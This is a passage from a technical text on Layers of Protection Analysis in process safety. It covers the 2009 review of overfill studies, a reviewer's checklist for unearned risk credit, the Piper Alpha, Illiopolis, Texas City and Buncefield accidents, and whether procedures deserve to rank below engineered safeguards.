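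In a separate 2013 study, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or roughly 70 per cent. The difference may arise because an accident damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary code works best where members already have a reason to follow it. The pollution data also predate the US association's requirement for independent certification, which might have strengthened the programme.

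All three studies measured what happened at members' own plants, not at their customers' sites. A supplier therefore can't cite them as evidence that its customers follow the rules on a data sheet, and the supplier's membership should earn no credit in a risk estimate for the product's use.

### What a supplier could claim

Suppose the depot's tankers make 1,000 deliveries a year. Customers measure their free space before 700 of them and get it wrong once in 100 times. Before the other 300 they guess, and get it wrong five times in 100:

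700 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.05 = 22 deliveries a year without enough space

The depot adds a contract term requiring measurement, which stops a third of the guessing. The total falls to 800 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.05 = 18 overflows a year, a reduction of less than a fifth. The hose connection, with a PFD of 0.01, would cut overflows from 22 a year to 0.22. If drivers bypassed it on 5 per cent of deliveries, there would be about 1.3 a year, still far fewer than with the contract term.

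Inspections fall between the two. Suppose ten customers with faulty gauges cause half of the 22 errors. The depot identifies nine of these customers and refuses to deliver until they repair their gauges, which leaves about 12 errors a year on its own deliveries. But if half of the refused customers buy from another supplier without making repairs, about five of the errors continue elsewhere. The depot can then claim the full reduction when assessing its own deliveries, but not when assessing the risk to the public.

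The next table applies the usual tests for a protection layer to each tool. The limits are judgements, not measured values.

| Tool | What the depot could claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data sheet | Nothing separate | None, because normal error rates assume that users have basic instructions |
| Use advised against | Nothing separate | None, for the same reason |
| Contract term | A lower error rate, if customers change what they do | Unannounced checks before and after |
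| Required training | A lower error rate, but no extra layer | Observation of trained staff at work |
| Site assessment | The measured share of unsuitable sites found, with a PFD no better than 0.1 | Second inspections of a sample, and new visits after changes |
| Refusal to supply | Removal of those deliveries from its own estimate | Delivery records, and an estimate of how many customers buy elsewhere |
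| Change to product or equipment | The PFD of the device, including bypasses | Tests and bypass records |

Double counting can also happen between companies, if the depot claims a reduction for instructions that are already factored into the customer's error rate. If those instructions contain a mistake, all 100 customers may repeat it, so the depot cannot treat their errors as independent.

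## Reviewing an analysis for credit that was not earned

In a finished calculation, a factor of 0.1 for a well-drilled alarm response looks the same as a factor of 0.1 for a training course. A reviewer has to tell them apart, often without visiting the site. The best public record of what reviewers find comes from Britain. After the Buncefield explosion, companies there sent LOPA studies of their fuel tanks to HSE, which asked its laboratory to examine a sample. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, concluded that most of the studies needed significant improvement.

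### What the 2009 review found

HSE supplied 15 studies. The reviewers tabulated the main figures for all 15 and examined seven in detail, chosen to avoid repeating the same type of site and delivery. They labelled the seven companies A to G. They worked only from the documents, took the descriptions of each site at face value, and warned that some of their comments might be wrong. They also declined to endorse any of the data. The studies provide examples of the errors, but because they all come from one industry, they cannot establish how common each error is elsewhere.

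The most common fault was copying values from tables in IEC 61511 without showing that they suited the site. The tables give only suggested ranges, and human error rates vary widely between sites. Analysts usually relied on the tables alone to assign an error probability of 0.1 to an operator's response to an alarm. Several claimed failure probabilities below 0.1 for alarms or trips that did not comply with the standard. In many studies, protection layers that should have been independent shared a level sensor or a controller.

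Some analysts used low staffing to justify a small chance that anyone would be near the tank, then used it again to justify a small chance of death. They should have estimated the chance of death given that someone was there.

No analyst explained how the team had identified the initiating events, so the reviewers could not tell whether any were missing. Only one study included a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the conclusion still holds when the inputs change, and it varied only one input.

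The total frequency of initiating events ranged from 0.00024 a year at Company A to about 12 a year at Company B, a 50,000-fold difference. Company B made about 14 times as many transfers, which explains only a small part of the gap.

### How the errors changed the estimates

Company D's analyst estimated how often a ship would overfill a tank by bringing too much fuel. The calculation started with four ship deliveries a year and multiplied them by five probabilities:

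- 0.001 for a third party failing to check the amount on board
- 0.01 for the ship carrying more than its documents showed
- 0.75 for an operator failing to notice while monitoring the transfer
- 0.001 for a second operator failing to notice at the tank
- 1/9 for the chance that the excess went to this particular tank

The result was 0.0000000033 a year, or once in 300 million years. Both operators appeared to rely on the same automatic gauge, which was also part of a protection layer. The factor of 1/9 would be valid only if the company had also divided its risk target among the tanks. Without the last three factors, the frequency is 0.00004 a year, 12,000 times higher. A ship often carries more than one tank can hold, so operators have to switch tanks during the delivery. Even the higher frequency omits failures to switch, which are a more likely mistake.

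Bridges and colleagues consider any calculated frequency below 0.0001 a year meaningless, because errors by the people who run and maintain the plant will probably outweigh everything else. They note that nuclear licensing studies put the risk of a core meltdown at 0.000001 a year per reactor, but they count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or 0.0006 a year. The comparison is rough because it pools reactors of different designs and ages. British companies have to work with targets far below 0.0001, so they cannot stop calculating there. But a reviewer who sees an everyday mistake estimated at once in millions of years should assume that something is wrong.

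At Company E, the same operator apparently responded to both high-level alarms. The analyst gave the two layers PFDs of 0.085 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.0085. Crediting only one response, at 0.1, raises the estimate almost twelvefold.

Company F's analyst confused a probability with a frequency. The study listed a valve's failure to close as 0.011 a year, but 0.011 was the chance of failure each time someone used the valve. The reviewers estimated 122 deliveries a year, which gives 1.3 failures a year. The company had recommended no further protection, but later decided to install a SIL 2 system.

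Company B claimed credit for equipment that it had not yet installed. Its analyst assumed there were two fuel detectors at the tank and put the chance of failing to detect an overflow at 0.019. Until those detectors were working, the site relied on an operator who walked round every two hours, so the figure should have been at least 0.75. The analyst also took some human error rates from an official worked example whose numbers were fictitious.

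When the reviewers substituted more realistic values for Company B's layers and conditional modifiers, the estimate rose from 0.00038 to 0.008 a year. The additional protection Company B needed rose from SIL 2 to SIL 3, which covers PFDs between 0.001 and 0.0001. But the reviewers suspected Company B had been too cautious about human error. Its analyst expected operators to miscalculate the free space about nine times a year, a figure the site could have checked against its own records.

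### Company G's credit for training and emergency procedures

Company G stored a liquid similar to petrol in two tanks, which it filled by pipeline from its own plant. Its analyst listed four initiating events:

- 0.05 a year for an operator failing to monitor the tank
- 0.2 for a failed level instrument
- 0.5 for a failed gauging system
- 0.2 for a failed inlet valve

These add up to 0.95 a year. The three protection layers were a manual shutdown (0.4), an operator's response to the gauge alarm (0.3) and an automatic valve trip (0.42), with a combined PFD of 0.0504. The analyst then applied four conditional modifiers: 0.4 for ignition, 1 for someone being present, 0.2 for staff training and familiarisation, and 0.5 for the site's fire alarm and emergency procedures.

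0.95 × 0.0504 × (0.4 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.0019 accidents a year

The modifiers multiply the total for all causes, so the training factor cut the estimated frequency of every cause to a fifth. But equipment failures accounted for 0.9 of the 0.95 initiating events a year, and training does not stop a level instrument from failing. Any effect of training on the operator's monitoring belonged in the error rate of 0.05. The fire alarm and emergency procedures can help only after fuel has escaped, and the analyst gave no evidence that they would save half of the people at risk. Chambers and colleagues said that neither factor was appropriate in a LOPA and suggested removing both, which raises the estimate tenfold, to 0.019 a year.

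Company G's headline figure was lower, at 0.000048 a year, because it included proposed improvements to the tanks. If the analyst used the same modifiers for that figure, removing the two disputed factors raises it to 0.00048. The company described 0.000048 as approaching the broadly acceptable level, so the reviewers inferred a target of about 0.000001. The corrected figure would be 480 times that target instead of 48 times.

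The reviewers also thought some of Company G's inputs were too cautious, including the 0.5 for the gauging system, although elsewhere they called its initiating frequencies too low. A sensitivity analysis can show how much these inputs affect the result. The next table starts with the existing protection and makes one change after another.

| Cumulative change | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| Company G's own inputs | 0.0019 |
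| Remove the training factor | 0.0096 |
| Remove the emergency procedures factor | 0.019 |
| Give the gauge alarm no credit when the level instrument or gauging system has failed | 0.052 |
| Reduce the gauging system's failure rate from 0.5 to 0.1 a year | 0.025 |

Correcting the cautious failure rate halves the estimate, but the result is still 13 times the company's own estimate. Adding a SIL 2 function with the lowest PFD that SIL 2 allows, 0.001, would leave 0.000025 accidents a year, 25 times the inferred target. The reviewers still considered SIL 2 reasonable because the data were so uncertain. To rely on that judgement, the company would need to show which other inputs were too cautious.

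The analyst should vary each input over the range the evidence allows, because changing them all by the same percentage reveals little. Doubling any PFD doubles the part of the result it multiplies, but doubling Company G's figure for operator monitoring adds only about 5 per cent to the total. Assumptions about independence need a separate test, as Company E's twelvefold error shows.

### A reviewer's checklist

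Similar errors occur outside fuel storage. King (2015), in *LOPA: Friend or Foe?*, describes anonymised cases from his work as a reliability specialist at the engineering company ABB. In one, a team gave an operator's response to a high-temperature alarm a PFD of 0.1. The response listed in the site's alarm manual was to check two valves and a flow. It did not include shutting off the steam heating the gas. The manual described the consequence of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, although the team had estimated up to 16 deaths. The operator also had only a few minutes to act. King thought a PFD of 1 would be more reasonable.

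In another case, the conditional modifiers multiplied to 0.000135, a reduction of more than 7,000-fold. An automatic system credited with that much risk reduction would face intense scrutiny. King suggests looking more closely whenever the product of the modifiers is below 0.01. That rule would have flagged Company B, whose product was 0.0004, but not Company G, whose product was 0.04. A reviewer therefore has to examine each modifier as well as the product.

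| Question | Sign of an error |
|---|---|
| Does each human error rate fit this task and site? | The only source is a table in a standard, or nobody knows where the figure came from |
| Does a procedure, training course or emergency plan have its own factor? | The analyst names no person, signal or action that would stop the accident |
| Does each factor apply to every cause it multiplies? | The same value runs down the whole column, even where the causes are equipment failures |
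| Can one fault defeat two layers, or start the accident and defeat a layer? | The same sensor, controller, valve or job title appears twice |
| Are the checks within a task independent? | An everyday mistake appears to happen once in thousands or millions of years |
| Has the analyst used one fact twice? | Low staffing justifies both a low chance of presence and a low chance of death |
| Can the alarm response stop the accident in time? | The alarm manual says "check" but names nothing to close or stop |
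| Does the protection exist today? | The description contains "proposed", "planned" or "might" |
| Do the units match? | A probability per task appears in a column of yearly frequencies |
| Has the analyst added up all the causes? | Each cause has its own sheet, and the analyst compares each with the full target |
| Which inputs could change the decision? | The study gives one result and no sensitivity analysis |
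| Did the team know how people do the job? | The attendance list includes no operator or human factors specialist |

A reviewer can start by setting every doubtful factor to 1 and recalculating. If the accident frequency still meets the target, the missing evidence matters less. If it does not, the company has to support the factor or add protection. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, give statistically significant records from the site as one example of good evidence. They warn that matching figures in two publications may not be corroboration, because one may have copied the other.

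### Whether practice has improved

The 2009 findings helped shape the LOPA appendix in the Health and Safety Executive's fuel-storage guidance, published that December. Regulators then asked for new studies covering the 50 British sites with tanks like Buncefield's. Chambers and Pearson found many of the same errors.

In one of the new studies, an operator read the tank gauge and a second operator confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. HSE's human factors specialists regard 0.001 as very low even for one operator, and the analyst made no allowance for dependence between the two. Under THERP's equation for moderate dependence, the second operator would miss about 14 per cent of the first one's errors. The combined probability would be about 0.00014, more than 140 times the analyst's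 figure.

Some analysts used HEART but left out the error-producing conditions. At the depot, that would have cut the estimated error probability from 0.012 to 0.003.

Chambers and Pearson saw some progress. In 2006, most analysts cited a single source for each figure, and few asked whether it suited their site. By 2011, they were supplying more evidence, though its quality still varied within and between studies. The paper does not count the errors, so readers cannot calculate a rate of improvement from it.

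Later evidence comes mainly from specialists' experience. In his 2016 talk, Chambers described industry's use of human reliability data as "slowly improving", although analysts still rarely studied the operator's task. In 2020, he reported seeing many studies that covered only one cause of an accident. Teams often took that cause from one line of an earlier hazard study without looking for other lines that led to the same accident. His examples came from 20 years of reviews, so some may have been old.

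In 2026, Bridges and colleagues still called it a major problem that analysts pick values from lists without validating them on site. They had also seen organisations split one automatic safety function into two on paper, which gives a lower PFD because the calculation ignores the shared controller. They also complained that companies use LOPA too often, a complaint that had appeared in *Key Issues with Implementing LOPA (Layer of Protection Analysis)* (2009). The method's originators had expected teams to use it for 1 to 5 per cent of the scenarios in a hazard study, but some clients now insist on it for every scenario.

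Regulators and consultants may see more than their share of bad studies, so their experience cannot show how common the errors are. The British studies had improved by 2011, but the later accounts give reviewers no reason to stop checking for the same faults.

### Why teams claim too much credit

Bridges and colleagues describe analysts who find that their estimate is above the target and then "cook" the numbers by adding conditional modifiers and enabling events. A reviewer can look for this by asking for earlier drafts. A factor added after the estimate missed the target needs especially good evidence.

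Pressure to pass is unlikely to explain every error in the 2009 sample, because 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or better automatic system. Habit probably played a large part. One engineer told Chambers and Pearson that his company had always used the same error probabilities, but did not know where they came from.

Such figures are harder to challenge from a desk. Chambers warned that desk-based teams may lack information about how operators do the job and what affects their performance, and may not include people with the right experience. King recalled a meeting where the drawing showed four tanks. The team knew the site had removed two of them six months earlier, but could not agree which two were left.

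Meetings can also discourage people from questioning the analysis. King argues that a team is less likely to look for missing causes if someone has filled in the worksheet beforehand. He warns that weeks of all-day sessions exhaust people and suggests meeting only from Tuesday to Thursday.

Few teams have anyone who specialises in human error. When regulators asked the British fuel sites to list everyone who had taken part in their studies, the lists included engineers, operators and safety managers but no human factors specialist. Chambers and Pearson recommend consulting one whenever operators perform safety-critical tasks. The specialist should first find out how the operator could fail, because HEART and THERP cannot produce a useful number without that information.

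Reviewers can be too strict as well. Bridges and colleagues believe that companies more often overestimate risk than underestimate it, and so buy safety systems they don't need. *LOPA - When the Solution Becomes the Problem!* (2016) similarly warned that rigid use of the method can exclude important safeguards and lead to many unnecessary instrumented systems. A reviewer should therefore also correct excessive caution, but separately from unearned credit.

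Chambers rejects the argument that optimistic and pessimistic assumptions may balance out. Suppose Company G kept its credit for training and emergency procedures on the grounds that it had assumed too high a gauging failure rate. If better records later reduced that rate from 0.5 to 0.1 a year, the estimate would fall from 0.0019 to 0.0011 but still include the unearned tenfold credit.

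## Accidents in which a procedure was the main barrier

A reviewer can judge whether an analyst gave a procedure fair credit, but can't know whether people will follow it when the plant depends on it. Accident investigators can establish what people did. Official investigators made detailed studies of four accidents between 1988 and 2005 at sites that relied heavily on people following procedures. None of the investigators reported that the site had assigned a PFD to its procedure. Any credit was informal. Either a hazard study accepted the procedure as adequate, or nobody examined it.

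### Piper Alpha, July 1988

Occidental operated Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires there killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. One was out of service for maintenance that had hardly begun. Contractors had also removed its relief valve for testing and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. They could not refit the valve before their shift ended, so they left the job until morning. At about 9.45 p.m. the other pump stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew about the maintenance but not about the missing valve, and began restarting the first pump. Condensate leaked past the plate and ignited at about 10 p.m.

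Occidental relied on permits to work so that operators would know which equipment was unfit to run. The pump and the valve had separate permits with no cross-reference. Suspended permits went to the safety office instead of staying in the control room, and nobody mentioned the valve at the shift handover. Cullen found that staff regularly departed from the written system. An accident that killed a rigger on the platform in September 1987 had exposed weaknesses in both permits and handovers, but Occidental had not corrected them.

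British law did not yet require offshore companies to submit a safety case, a documented argument that they have their major hazards under control. Cullen criticised Occidental's managers for assessing such hazards superficially.

The permit procedure did not require locks on the pump's isolation valves. A lock would have made the night shift look for whoever held the key. Staff had also disabled another engineered safeguard, the automatic start on the fire pumps, to protect divers in the water. Once the fire had started, nobody could reach the pumps to start them manually.

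Cullen made 106 recommendations. Companies were to lock and tag isolation valves, keep a permit in force until the job was complete, and display permits where operators could see which equipment was unavailable. They would also have to submit safety cases to the regulator.

### Formosa Plastics, Illiopolis, April 2004

Formosa Plastics made PVC at Illiopolis, Illinois, by reacting highly flammable vinyl chloride under heat and pressure. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), on the night of 23 April 2004 an operator who had been washing out one reactor went to the lower floor to drain it and stopped at the wrong reactor. This reactor was in the middle of a batch, at about 70 psi, and its bottom valve would not open because an interlock held it shut above 10 psi. The operator connected an emergency air hose directly to the valve, which overrode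 the interlock.

About 7 tonnes of vinyl chloride escaped into the building and exploded within minutes. Five workers died, three were seriously injured, and the authorities evacuated about 150 residents. The plant was still closed three years later. Because the operator was among the dead, the CSB reconstructed this sequence from the positions of valves and hoses, and describes it only as the most likely one.

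The hose was there for another procedure. If a reaction threatened to run out of control, operators had to connect the reactor to an empty one, which meant opening the bottom valve under pressure. This was meant to keep the relief valve from opening and releasing vinyl chloride, a release the company would have had to report. A supervisor had to authorise each use of the hose but did not have to be present. Anyone could reach the hose, and nothing recorded its use.

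Borden Chemical, the plant's previous owner, had studied the hazard twice. In 1992 its team recommended that a supervisor witness every override and that the hose be replaced with a system that needed a supervisor's key. Borden did neither. In 1999 another team considered what would happen if someone emptied a working reactor by mistake, which had already happened at least once. The team foresaw fire and injuries, but accepted the interlock, procedures and training as suitable safeguards. The CSB thought a LOPA would probably have given the interlock no credit, because people could bypass it easily and without trace. It thought the same of the rule about authorisation.

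Formosa had a clear warning two months before the explosion. In February 2004 another operator used the hose without permission and transferred the contents of a working reactor, releasing vinyl chloride to the air. The company retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion came 22 days after the deadline. No surviving records show whether the operator on duty that night had received the retraining.

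Operators on the lower floor could guess whether a reactor was running more easily than they could find out. They could not see its status from there, did not normally carry radios, and had to climb the stairs to check. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it eliminated the position of group leader, whose holders had been available to answer such questions, and left one supervisor to cover the whole site.

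Two other Formosa plants had similar accidents, both without an explosion. At Baton Rouge in 2003, an operator drained the wrong reactor, and the plant then locked its drain valves and gave only supervisors the keys. Managers at Illiopolis heard about the accident but thought it irrelevant because Baton Rouge had no interlock. At Delaware City in 2005, each valve had two locks, and the cleaning operator and the control room operator held one key each. Under site policy, the control room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, so nobody else checked that the cleaning operator had the right reactor. The cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong one and opened its valve.

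The CSB recommended that Formosa control bypasses at every plant, design its processes so that human error is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and use LOPA for high-risk hazards. After the explosion, Formosa's other plants began requiring a manager's signature for each bypass, an alternative safeguard while the bypass was in place, and a new decision every 24 hours on whether to continue it. The CSB believes that such a policy, together with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion.

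### BP Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while almost none came out. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, the closest 37 metres from the base of the stack.

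The start-up procedure required operators to fill the tower to the 50 per cent mark on the level gauge, about 2 metres up, and to let an automatic valve send the excess to storage. The night shift filled it until the gauge read 99 per cent. In the morning the operator at the controls shut the outlet valve, apparently because of a misunderstanding about which storage tank was full.

Filling the tower too high was normal practice. The level tended to swing during a start-up, and if it fell too far the furnace that heated the liquid could be damaged. The gauge covered only the bottom 2.7 metres, so above that operators could not tell how much liquid they had. The CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the last one:

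- In 15 of them, the level rose beyond the range of the gauge, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour.
- The tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm point, compared with about five below its low-level alarm point.
- Only one start-up kept both level and pressure within their limits.

BP had not treated any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal. Engineers and supervisors told investigators they had not known about the departures, although the records were available to them. The site had never set a safe upper limit for the tower's level, so its system for tracking departures from such limits would not have caught these.

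A 1993 hazard study had counted the level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a separate review of the relief system had used them to argue that an overfill was not credible. BP still did not list the instruments as critical, and the CSB found no record of work on the level gauge in the previous five years. On the day of the accident, the gauge read 78 per cent and falling when the liquid was actually 48 metres up. The separate high-level alarm did not sound, and a sight glass that could have shown the true level had been too dirty to read for years. Technicians had started to check the alarms before the start-up, but a supervisor told them there was no time and then initialled the form as if the checks were complete.

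The tower had no automatic shutdown for high level, so even with working instruments, preventing an overfill would have depended on an operator noticing the level and acting. The vent stack also had no flare to burn off what came out. BP's engineers had proposed connecting one in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

The CSB argued that a failure this serious may need several active safeguards, such as a device that cuts the feed as the level rises. It asked the American Petroleum Institute to revise its guidance on vent stacks and on where companies may put trailers. It also called for an independent panel to examine BP's safety culture, and the panel found significant process-safety problems at all five of the company's US refineries.

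### Buncefield, December 2005

The Buncefield explosion on 11 December 2005 injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, largely because it happened early on a Sunday morning. The fire burned for five days and engulfed over 20 tanks. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites in Britain, explains why a petrol tank overflowed.

Supervisors in the control room filled the tank by watching a level gauge and responding to its three alarms. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The alarms took their signal from the gauge, so none sounded. The tank kept filling, overflowed at 5.37, and lost more than 250,000 litres before the vapour exploded at about 6 a.m.

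The written filling procedures lacked detail and did not explain how to choose a tank or whether anyone could deliberately fill one past its alarms. The eight supervisors each used the alarms differently and sometimes let the level rise past the second or even the third. Shift handover notes covered only one of the three pipelines that fed the site, and on the night of the accident the supervisors seem to have been unsure which pipeline was filling which tank. Nobody had assessed the risks of the control room's work. A contractor had written the legally required safety report, and the operating company's board had never scrutinised it.

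The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, which is about once a week, or 50 times a year. In Chambers's worked example of a similar overflow, a gauge is assumed to stick or read low once in ten years. An analyst who had used his figure for this tank would have underestimated how often the gauge stuck by a factor of 500.

The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the pipeline valves whatever the gauge or the supervisors did. To test it, technicians raised a lever to simulate a full tank, then returned the lever to the horizontal, where a padlock was supposed to hold it. If the lever dropped below the horizontal, the switch could not work. The supplier had not explained this, and the maintenance contractor seems to have thought the padlock was only meant to deter tampering, so nobody fitted it. After each test, the lever could be left in the disabled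 position or fall into it later.

The people who disabled the switch at Buncefield were testing it and believed they had left it ready for use, whereas somebody at Illiopolis chose to override a working interlock. At the hypothetical depot, leaving the lever down after every test would raise the shut-off's PFD from 0.01 to 1 and the accident frequency from 0.0001 to 0.01 a year, even with more reliable electronics or more frequent tests.

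The manufacturer later added a pin that stopped the lever from going below the horizontal, so the padlock's function no longer depended on people understanding it.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. The board reasoned that a gauge and a high-level alarm are not independent if both rely on the operator.

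The board also wanted sites to test every part of the new systems, including the valves, and wanted the industry to look for better level detectors. Testing an ordinary switch fully means raising the fuel to the emergency level, which risks an overflow, so staff are often reluctant to do it. The board suggested fitting the detector in a small external tank, where technicians could test it with real liquid. It also recommended that the site receiving the fuel always be able to stop the flow. At Buncefield, nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button shown on the control room screen.

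### How the failures compare

Each accident involved more than one kind of failure.

| Accident | Error | Routine departure | Lost information | Deliberate bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | None established as the main cause | Staff often ignored parts of the permit system | The night shift did not know about the missing valve | Fire pumps on manual to protect divers |
| Illiopolis | Operator went to the wrong reactor | One earlier unauthorised override, but no evidence of how common they were | No sign on the lower floor of which reactors were running | Operator used the hose without permission |
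| Texas City | Operator shut the outlet after a misunderstanding | Crews overfilled the tower at most start-ups | Day shift did not know what the night shift had done | None, as there was no automatic shutdown to bypass |
| Buncefield | Contractor misunderstood the padlock | Supervisors filled past alarms and reset the gauge without logging it | Supplier did not explain the padlock | None |

The combinations matter more than the individual entries. Suppose operators at a plant like Illiopolis go to the wrong reactor once in 1,000 cleanings, and use the hose without permission once in 1,000 ordinary valve operations. An analyst who multiplied the two would expect the accident once in a million cleanings. But an operator at the wrong reactor finds that the valve will not open, and the hose is the obvious way to open it. If half of the operators in that position use it, the accident happens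 once in 2,000 cleanings, 500 times as often. At Illiopolis, going to the wrong reactor gave the operator a reason to use the hose, and the operator probably thought the reactor held only washing water.

Adding people does little to make up for lost information. If another member of Piper Alpha's night shift had checked the decision to restart the pump, they would probably have agreed with it, because the permit for the valve was in a different office. A second technician at Buncefield with the same instructions would also have left off the padlock. An analyst should treat such checks as completely dependent unless the checker has a separate source of information, such as a lock on the equipment.

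At Texas City, every crew departed from the start-up procedure because following it risked damaging the furnace. Retraining one crew would not have removed that risk. BP needed to fix the swings in liquid level or change the procedure.

The more recent accident at PEMEX Deer Park, which the CSB reported on in 2026, combined two of the types in the table, lost information and an error. The Optima Belle explosion, also recent, adds a type that is missing from the table, because staff followed a limit that was wrong.

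### Why accident reports cannot give a failure rate

These cases do not show how often procedures fail, because investigators write reports only when protection has failed. There are no such reports on the nights when someone at Piper Alpha read a permit and left a pump alone.

The number of accidents also depends on how widely companies use each kind of protection. Suppose procedures guard against 9,000 dangerous situations a year and fail in one of every 100, while automatic devices guard against 1,000 and fail in one of every 50. There would be 90 accidents involving procedures and 20 involving devices, so 82 per cent of the accidents would involve a failed procedure even though procedures were twice as reliable. The four accidents described here are an even more selective sample, because all of them come from sites that relied on procedures.

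Chance also affects which failures become public. An operator at Baton Rouge made much the same mistake as the operator at Illiopolis and released about 3.6 tonnes of vinyl chloride. The cloud dispersed without igniting, and the accident became known mainly because the CSB looked into it after five people had died at Illiopolis.

The Texas City start-ups are unusual because the CSB could count the uneventful ones. Crews had gone beyond the range of the gauge in 14 of the 18 earlier start-ups, so the 50 per cent limit gave almost no protection, but exceeding the range was also a weak predictor of disaster by itself. The closed outlet probably mattered more than the high level at the start of the day, although the high level might have looked like the decisive mistake if the investigators had studied only the last start-up.

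Fourteen start-ups without a disaster are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a disaster in almost one such start-up in five. The crews may nevertheless have seen them as proof that the practice was safe.

Nobody could have made a similar count at Illiopolis, because using the hose left no record. Neither Formosa nor the CSB could know how often operators had used it without permission, or how often an operator had found a valve shut, climbed the stairs and discovered their mistake.

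The tank gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in about three months, and until the last night either somebody noticed or the tank never got too full. If all 14 occasions had really tested the supervisors, one failure would give a PFD of about 0.07, which is better than the usual 0.1 for an operator's response, but with so few cases the true figure could be as high as 0.3. Many of the occasions were probably not real tests, because the tank was not about to overflow. Supervisors could have recorded what happened each time in the site's electronic defect log, but they did not use it consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking.

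## Whether procedures deserve to rank below hardware

Accident reports explain how procedures fail, but they cannot establish whether equipment would have failed less often. The case for ranking hardware higher is an argument about how the two work, and it has four premises:

1. Hardware works whether or not anyone chooses to comply.
2. Engineers can measure how often it fails.
3. It does not depend on the person whose error started the accident.
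4. Someone can inspect it and find out whether it is ready.

Each premise is true only up to a point.

### How well the premises hold

Hardware depends on people to install it, test it and leave it switched on. The technicians who tested the high-level switch at Buncefield left it unable to work. But the depot's shut-off needs a technician to act correctly once a year, and a colleague can check the result afterwards, while the free-space rule needs an operator to comply 100 times a year, sometimes with a ship waiting. Hardware loses this advantage if people disable it often enough. A shut-off that is out of service for a fifth of the year has a PFD of at least 0.2, which is worse than the usual 0.1 for a well-drilled operator.

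Sites can measure human failure too, and published failure rates for hardware may be far too low for a particular site, as they would have been for the gauge at Buncefield. Even so, human failure rates are harder to establish, because people, unlike valves, often behave differently when they are watched. One crew's record is also a poor guide to another's, whereas a manufacturer can pool results from thousands of identical valves.

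Hardware safeguards are not automatically independent either. Two devices can share a sensor, or the same contractor can disable both on one visit. A second operator from another work group may be more independent of the first than those devices are of each other. However, an engineer can find a shared sensor on a drawing and add another one, but cannot tell from a drawing whether one colleague will trust another's figures.

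Inspection works only if people understand what they see, and the technicians at Buncefield did not. But a full test can expose a hardware fault, whereas watching one operator follow a procedure does not show whether the operator on a later shift will follow it when working alone.

Hardware also has a weakness that the four premises leave out: it can only do what its designer foresaw. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw. Its computers registered it as still in the air and prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust.

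### The Norwegian regulator's comparison

PSA compares the strengths and weaknesses of technical systems and people in an emergency:

| | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Technical systems | Always in place; process many signals quickly; carry out fixed actions in sequence or all at once | Inflexible; may fail in situations nobody defined in advance; complex maintenance can introduce faults |
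| People | Flexible; notice new patterns; can assess complex and unforeseen situations | May misunderstand, make errors, lose track of the situation or act slowly |

PSA concludes that companies should normally prefer passive barriers, such as firewalls, to active ones, and automatic barriers to those that need someone to act. It also says companies should weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each type of barrier in each situation, and that dividing the work between people and equipment is often beneficial.

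This is a general judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that the ranking is most convincing for tasks that someone can specify completely in advance. Closing a valve when fuel reaches a set level is one such task, and it has to happen quickly, so the depot should automate it. Working out why two gauges disagree is a better job for a person.

### The critique from Safety-II

Some safety researchers think the ranking is based on a mistaken view of people. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, use "Safety-I" for the traditional aim of having as few things as possible go wrong. They argue that it treats people mainly as a hazard, because people vary more than machines do. Their alternative, Safety-II, aims to have as many things as possible go right. In this view, things usually go right because people are able to adjust. Safety-II grew out of resilience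 engineering, the study of how organisations cope with changing and unexpected conditions.

The argument depends on a distinction between work as imagined, which is what managers and procedures describe, and work as done. The two differ because no procedure can cover every shortage, interruption and conflict between goals. Hollnagel and colleagues give the example of an emergency department, where doctors who had to read and apply a guideline of 50 or more pages for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Doctors adjust instead, and these adjustments produce both the good results and the occasional bad one. If so, a manager who suppresses them will also lose some of the good results.

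Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, argues that a procedure is a resource people have to interpret, and that safety comes from skill in judging when and how to adapt it. He offers several kinds of evidence:

- People also depart from procedures when nothing goes wrong, so finding a departure before an accident does not prove that it was the cause.
- Workers in a labour dispute can bring a job to a halt simply by following every rule.
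- Naval aircraft carriers have a remarkable safety record, although researchers in the 1980s found that crews had written down little of how they worked.
- In the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949, the firefighters who died had kept to a rule that they carry their tools everywhere.

These examples show that following procedures does not guarantee safety. They do not show how often following a procedure does harm, and constant practice may explain much of the carriers' record.

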